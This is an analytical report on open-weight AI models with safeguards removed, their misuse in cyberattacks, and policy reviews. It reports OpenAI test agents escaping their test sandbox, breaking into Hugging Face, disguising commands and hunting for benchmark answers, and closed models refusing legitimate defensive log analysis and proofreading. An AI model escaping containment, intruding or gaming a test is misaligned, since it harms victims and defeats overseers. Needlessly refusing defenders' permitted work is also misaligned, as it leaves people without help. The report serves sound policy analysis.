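In laboratory experiments, a little fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often skip this step, because other people have already modified many open models and posted them for anyone to download.

### Counting models without safeguards

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site. The 2026 count covers only models with certain labels, while the study identified uncensored models in its own way, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the number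 fell. The study also found that the number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

Many of the entries in such totals are copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything the best-known producers had published. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 entries and rejected 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 comprised 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models, and 178 malicious datasets. If originals make up the same share of Stokel-Walker's total, it includes about 1,800 originals, some of which may be different people's modifications of the same released model.

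The compressed copies still matter because they can run on cheaper hardware, such as a gaming computer. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, so some people may be running one without having looked for it.

Download figures are hard to interpret too. The models in the 2025 study averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but the tenth most popular had 2.6 million. The top ten accounted for at least 14% of all downloads, and a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. RealSafe's safer model had only a few hundred in a month. That is just one model, but people seem to want models that refuse less far more than they want models that refuse more.

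None of these figures measures harm. A label is only the poster's claim about the model. One creator claims a modified GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, and others claim their version has produced working ransomware, but they are all advertising their own work. Many users have harmless reasons to want such a model. The developer of a program for removing refusals says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. He has an interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who worries about the models, also says they help security professionals investigate flaws.

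The counts are better evidence that modified models are easy to get, which weakens any defence that relies on making safeguards expensive to remove.

### What the host allows

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model modified only to stop refusing requests may not break this rule, because its maker can say it was designed to answer all kinds of questions.

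In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. The same person's other modified models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 whose files are available only to users who accept certain conditions. So did several models that other people market for offensive use. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study, found that the site had flagged only 1,916 of the uncensored models, or 16.5%, as unsuitable for some audiences. A flag warns visitors but doesn't stop them from downloading the model.

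Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He objects to making the modified models available to everyone on a large scale. A stricter policy would mainly affect casual misusers.

Other experts disagree about whether such models should be public. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model's internal calculations controls refusal, told Transformer that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no limits.

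### Recorded misuse

Sexual deepfakes provide some of the clearest evidence of tools made for a harmful purpose. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures, including a former member of Trump's cabinet. A month later, Moon (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that most of the models researchers had investigated on the site would generate deepfakes without the subject's consent.

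A tool for making fake nudes of a particular politician has few innocent uses, so finding one on a public site is much stronger evidence of misuse than finding a model labelled "uncensored". It doesn't show how many images people have made with the tool, though. Retraining the underlying image model for safety wouldn't protect the politician, but a social network could use a detector to stop the images from spreading on its platform.

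The two best-documented recent cases of computer attacks involved open-weight models, but investigators haven't shown that anyone had removed the models' safeguards.

In one case, an attacker broke into South Korean banks and other financial firms in the autumn of 2026. Shinhan Bank reported that the attack exposed the details of about 25,000 customers (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). A week later, the country's financial regulator put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

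The security company CrowdStrike (2026) investigated the campaign and found that the attacker had used an automated hacking tool developed in China, mostly with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. He had also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of a coding agent. According to the news site Bot Mutiny (2026), CrowdStrike thought he had probably accessed the DeepSeek model through a reseller.

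If CrowdStrike is right, the attacker's main model ran on someone else's servers. The operator could have monitored his requests or cut him off, which no one can do to a person running his own copy. But open weights let anyone offer a hosted service, including companies that don't vet their customers. Still, a ban on sharing modified models might not have prevented this attack.

In late October, CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used the same hacking tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model in a campaign against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that the group used one of its control servers to attack targets in at least 14 countries in 11 days, and that it broke deep into the networks of two Latin American foreign ministries. These findings come only from CrowdStrike. If the attribution is correct, the campaign fits poorly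 with the assumption that defenders have more compute, because a state-backed group may be better equipped than a small country's foreign ministry.

The public record probably understates the misuse of downloaded models. CrowdStrike obtained records of the AI sessions in both campaigns because the attackers had left files exposed on the internet. A careful criminal who runs a modified model on his own computer leaves no records with a model provider, and his victim may never learn which model he used. The few confirmed cases are therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare, but neither they nor the thousands of models on Hugging Face show that it is common.

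### The evidence behind the reviews

Officials first had to judge the risk with even less information. NTIA, acting on an executive order, received 332 public comments and consulted widely for its July 2024 report. It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being.

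NTIA acknowledged that its evidence was limited. It said that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what the models could do, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also said that it could offer relatively little insight into future models, so its recommendation is best read as a judgement about the models of 2024. Two years later, AISI observed an unmodified open model complete an attack on a simulated company network.

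The International AI Safety Report rests mainly on published research. Its November 2025 update, on technical safeguards, drew heavily on experiments. These are good evidence that people can remove safeguards, but they don't show how many have done so to cause harm. The 2026 edition covers a wider range of evidence, including AI companies' accounts of how attackers and defenders use their systems. Those accounts tend to come from companies that run closed models, because these companies can see what their customers do. The report summarises the evidence for governments and doesn't recommend particular policies.

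The two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had access to material that the scientists lacked. Their report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) draws on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding platform Cursor. The committees also consulted AI developers and security executives, held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

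Most of the evidence the committees describe is about who uses Chinese models and how the models became so good. Their investigation focused on the models' origins, their training and how companies obtain them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). This is a benign use of modified open models. The committees also used a government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which mainly concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The advisory helps explain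 why Chinese models are so capable, but not how people misuse them.

The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer was evidently Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with open ones, and that is a reason to want independent tests. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though, also show an open model catching up with a recent Anthropic one.

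The chairmen concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in computer security. The change is smaller than it sounds, because their example implies a five-month gap and AISI had already measured a gap of four to seven months.

The chairmen also present the South Korean attacks as an early warning. The attacks show that criminals can do real damage with open-weight models. But the chairmen's argument is partly about the danger of models with their safeguards removed, and CrowdStrike's published findings don't show that the attacker needed a private copy or a model without safeguards.

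The technology industry had published its own view in July in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. The letter argues by analogy with open-source software and offers no data on misuse. Its signatories accept that developers lose control of their weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a ban and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard favours openness when harm is hard to observe, as it is when someone misuses a model on their own computer.

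Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that 235 companies had signed the letter by early August and interpreted it as an attempt to head off government limits on open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although most of their models are closed, and that Anthropic did not. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or use open models in their products. They include DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, and CrowdStrike, whose chief executive, George Kurtz, warned in November that frontier capability was now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails".

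### How far the reviews rely on defenders

The industry letter relies on defenders most directly. It argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but it doesn't show that they will prevent as much harm as attackers can cause. The letter also doesn't make Zuckerberg's claim that defenders will get more from the same model by using more compute. It does ask for wider access to compute, but for start-ups and researchers and as a way to spread AI. It comes closest to counter-training when it says that open weights let outsiders develop and improve safeguards over time, though those safeguards would still have to reach the people who run the models.

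NTIA relied more on the government. It preferred to keep evaluating open models and build the capacity to respond, so that officials could act if the evidence changed (NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*). That could work for models not yet released, but for those already in circulation, the government could take only partial measures, such as asking hosts to remove them.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report treated society's resilience as one layer of protection among several, and did not assume that it would be enough. It left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in computer security, and noted that little money was going into resilience.

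The House chairmen also call for stronger defences, which they group with sharing information on threats in one of their five sets of recommendations. The other four are to build American alternatives to the Chinese models, find out which models organisations are running, penalise illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. American open-weight models might reduce dependence on China, but someone could download and modify them for misuse just as easily.

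None of these reviews bases its case on defenders retraining released models. South Korea's experience suggests that even using existing models can be difficult. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the country's Financial Services Commission, told parliament that "we ultimately have no choice but to use AI" against attacks that use it, according to reporting by Lee. But rules on separating banks' networks limited the use of outside AI and security services to look for weaknesses. Officials had been discussing how to relax those rules since June and were still considering it when the attacks came. More compute would not have changed the rules. By 8 October, regulators had also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed, according to Park, and Lee Eog-weon admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

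## Defenders using open models in real incidents

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Unlike South Korea's banks, the company was free to use outside AI, and its staff used an open-weight model to find out what the agent had done. Zuckerberg and CEPA both cite the incident as an argument for open models. It is unusually well documented because Hugging Face and the company responsible for the agent have both published accounts.

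### The intrusion and the response

The recorded activity began early on Thursday 9 July and ended on Monday 13 July. The agent prepared the attack from servers outside Hugging Face, got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials, and spread through several internal systems. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions. Almost two thirds of them happened on the Saturday and Sunday, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

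Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) partly credits AI with detecting the intrusion. Language models sort the company's security alerts to separate real threats from routine noise, and a link between several alerts revealed the attack. According to noze, the fuller account of 27 July reported that several monitoring tools had raised alerts, but nobody had ranked them as urgent enough or connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

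The security team cut off the agent's network access on the Monday. Staff also fixed the flaws it had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to the company's summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent had opened was five datasets connected with tests of hacking skill.

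To establish this, the staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. The work required submitting many real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

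On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which had wrongly suspected either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

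OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, according to its later technical report. It learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and found, Willison recounts, that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

### What GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The agent had disguised many of its commands, and the model helped decipher most of them. Decoding the traffic revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs, according to noze. Any stolen password the staff missed could have let an attacker back in.

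Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. With a hosted model, staff would have had to send the logs to another company, even if the model had refused none of their requests.

Some press coverage gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. The South China Morning Post's headline credited it with containing the attack (Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*), and Fortune's first report said it detected the attack as well (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face attributes the detection to its alert system and does not name the model behind it. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says GLM-5.2 was used after the security team had contained the intrusion. Containment and analysis may have overlapped a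 little, since OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had begun both with open models by the time the companies spoke.

Zuckerberg's description also goes further than the evidence. In the Meta essay, he wrote that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse logs, which was valuable in helping people understand the attack. But it lists the repair of the flaw that let the attacker in separately, and doesn't say that GLM-5.2 had any part in it.

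A claim by David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, would support Zuckerberg better. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sacks wrote on social media that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle. But Sacks opposes such restrictions, and his brief remark is thin evidence compared with Hugging Face's detailed account.

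### Whether this was counter-training

Hugging Face ran a quantised copy of the model Z.ai had published, in which the weights are rounded so that the model needs less memory. NVIDIA (2026) made this copy and released it on 25 June, two weeks before the attack, for developers who want a ready-made model. Quantising changes the weights but doesn't make a model better at defence. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention any fine-tuning, and neither does noze's summary of the fuller account.

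Hugging Face's success, like Big Sleep's, is therefore a case of defenders making good use of a model that somebody else had trained. Hugging Face did not retrain an open model against its attacker. Team Atlanta did retrain one for the AI Cyber Challenge, but the organisers had planted the flaws and nobody was attacking.

The incident is also weak evidence about offsetting the misuse of a released model, because the attacking models were closed and one of them had never been released. OpenAI has far more chips than Hugging Face, and its models were stronger than GLM-5.2. Hugging Face could still stop the attack because it controlled the servers the models had broken into and could cut the connection. By then the agent had already reached the test solutions it was looking for.

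Safety retraining would probably have made GLM-5.2 less useful here, because the staff needed a model that would read real attack commands without refusing. RealSafe-R1 refused many harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and a version of GLM-5.2 retrained in the same way might have refused the logs, as Opus and Fable did. People who investigate attacks, like the security professionals who download models without safeguards, have reason to prefer a model that refuses less.

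A defensive model would have been more promising. Hugging Face could, for example, train a detector on the agent's recorded actions to recognise a similar attack sooner. It could not have done this during the attack, because the training examples were the agent's commands, and many of them were unreadable until GLM-5.2 helped decode them. A better detector might not have helped much in July, since the existing tools did raise alerts and the weakness was in the company's response.

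### The dispute over refusals

Many commentators focused more on the refusals than on GLM-5.2's analysis. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. He added that Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the incident and passed him to a less capable model instead. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage" (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026).

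Hugging Face's Delangue concluded that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. He told Forlini that closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack because they might refuse to examine the evidence or might flag the defender's account. Sacks also thought the safeguards had impaired the defence, and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform.

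Hugging Face's written disclosure was more cautious. The company said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its findings to the developers. It advised defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Four days later, a staff member published instructions for doing so in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). Hugging Face benefits if other companies take this advice, because its business depends on open models, but the refusals were still a real obstacle.

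The cautious version is easier to defend. A safeguard can stop many misusers and still block some defenders, who then need another model. The incident is also weak evidence of how well safeguards on hosted models stop criminals, because OpenAI had switched its safeguards off for a test. A criminal using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have met protections designed to block this kind of work. The attacks on South Korean financial firms support Olejnik's argument better, because that attacker mostly used an open-weight model.

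Telling closed models to help anyone who claims to be a defender would not solve the problem. AsiaOne notes that in other recent attacks, people passed their work off to models as legitimate defence. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued in the same article that developers should keep their safeguards but control which customers get which abilities. Access would then depend on who the customer is rather than how they word a request.

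The incident also became part of the argument about Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. He accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden back doors, but wanted policymakers to count the loss to defenders as well. His point is strong for July 2026, when GLM-5.2 was among the most capable models anyone could download. It would be weaker if an American open-weight model were equally good, which is one of the things the House committee chairmen want. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether it had tried an existing American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss.

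### Vetted access to stronger models

Kothari's proposal resembles what some developers already do. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models since April 2026 and offers the Fable models more widely. Willison says Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a software flaw into a working attack. AsiaOne reports that Fable 5 also passes security questions to an older model. A vetted defender with access to Mythos would therefore have had a better chance of getting the logs analysed than Hugging Face had with Fable.

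The restricted models are also very capable. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. In the benchmark's original results, which Willison quotes, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them (17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), GPT-5.4 solved 54, and every other model solved fewer than 15. These tasks test attack skills, but defenders also need to know which flaws an attacker could use so they can decide which to fix first.

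GLM-5.2 trails the closed models by more on some tasks than on others. Tom's Hardware reported that on a test of long office projects, GLM-5.2 had a rating of 1,266, compared with 1,587 for Fable 5 and 1,356 for Opus 4.8. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 321 points, like Fable 5's over GLM-5.2, normally means winning about 86% of direct comparisons. GLM-5.2 was much closer on a test of command-line work, with 81 points to Opus 4.8's 85.

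A weaker model that accepts all the work can still be more useful than a stronger one that refuses much of it:

share of the work done = (1 − r) × q

Here r is the share of the work that the model refuses, and q is the share of the rest that it does correctly. In an invented example, a closed model that refuses 60% of the logs and handles 90% of the rest correctly completes 36% of the work. An open model that refuses nothing and gets 70% right completes 70%. The closed model would do better only if it refused less than about 22% of the logs. If it refused nothing for vetted defenders, it would complete 90%, so vetted access would be the best choice for anyone who had it and was willing to send the logs outside the company.

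Hugging Face did not have trusted access in time. OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into its trusted access programme on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, as part of its response to having caused the attack. If a well-known AI company with its own security team was outside the programme, many hospitals and small firms probably are too. They can apply in advance, as OpenAI encourages defenders to do, but an application made during a four-day attack may come too late.

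Vetted access can also disappear. Forlini reported that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards on security tasks. Fable was available again by the time Hugging Face tried it, but a defender who had planned to rely on either model in the intervening weeks would have needed another one. Defenders don't face this risk with a model they have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw it.

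The provider's control can also limit the harm from stolen credentials. The agent in July used credentials it had found on the public internet. A thief who obtained a vetted defender's credentials the same way would have a powerful model with few refusals, but the provider could cancel the account once it noticed.

Some defenders also can't self-host because they lack suitable hardware or people who know how to run it. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether companies with few chips could do the same. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop AI machines at moderate cost. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, many medium-sized companies could afford the hardware for this kind of defence. In that case, having enough compute to run the model matters more for defenders than having more compute than the attacker.

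### How quickly the flaws were fixed

The two sets of repairs that followed the incident show how much a repair's effect depends on who controls the software. On 16 July, three days after the last recorded attack, Hugging Face reported that it had closed the flaws in its dataset software that had allowed the intrusion. Because the software ran on Hugging Face's own servers, the repair protected the whole service at once.

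The other repair was to Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and delivering software packages. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI then had its models look for more flaws and reported the results to JFrog. By 28 July, JFrog had published a new version whose release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, according to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026). That was nine days after OpenAI first noticed the suspicious activity. Some of the eight may have taken longer to fix, since OpenAI had reported an earlier flaw in Artifactory on 6 July.

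JFrog's repair of Artifactory is modest evidence that a developer with a powerful closed model can help a software company fix its product quickly. The evidence comes from one product, and an embarrassing incident had given everyone a reason to hurry. Customers who run Artifactory on their own machines were not protected until they installed JFrog's release. Projects run by volunteers may take longer, as the backlog in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme suggests.

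Most of the agent's attempts in July failed, as Forlini notes, but it could try again almost immediately after each failure. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". According to noze, the agent spread furthest through a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights. Hugging Face could have corrected that in advance without using AI.
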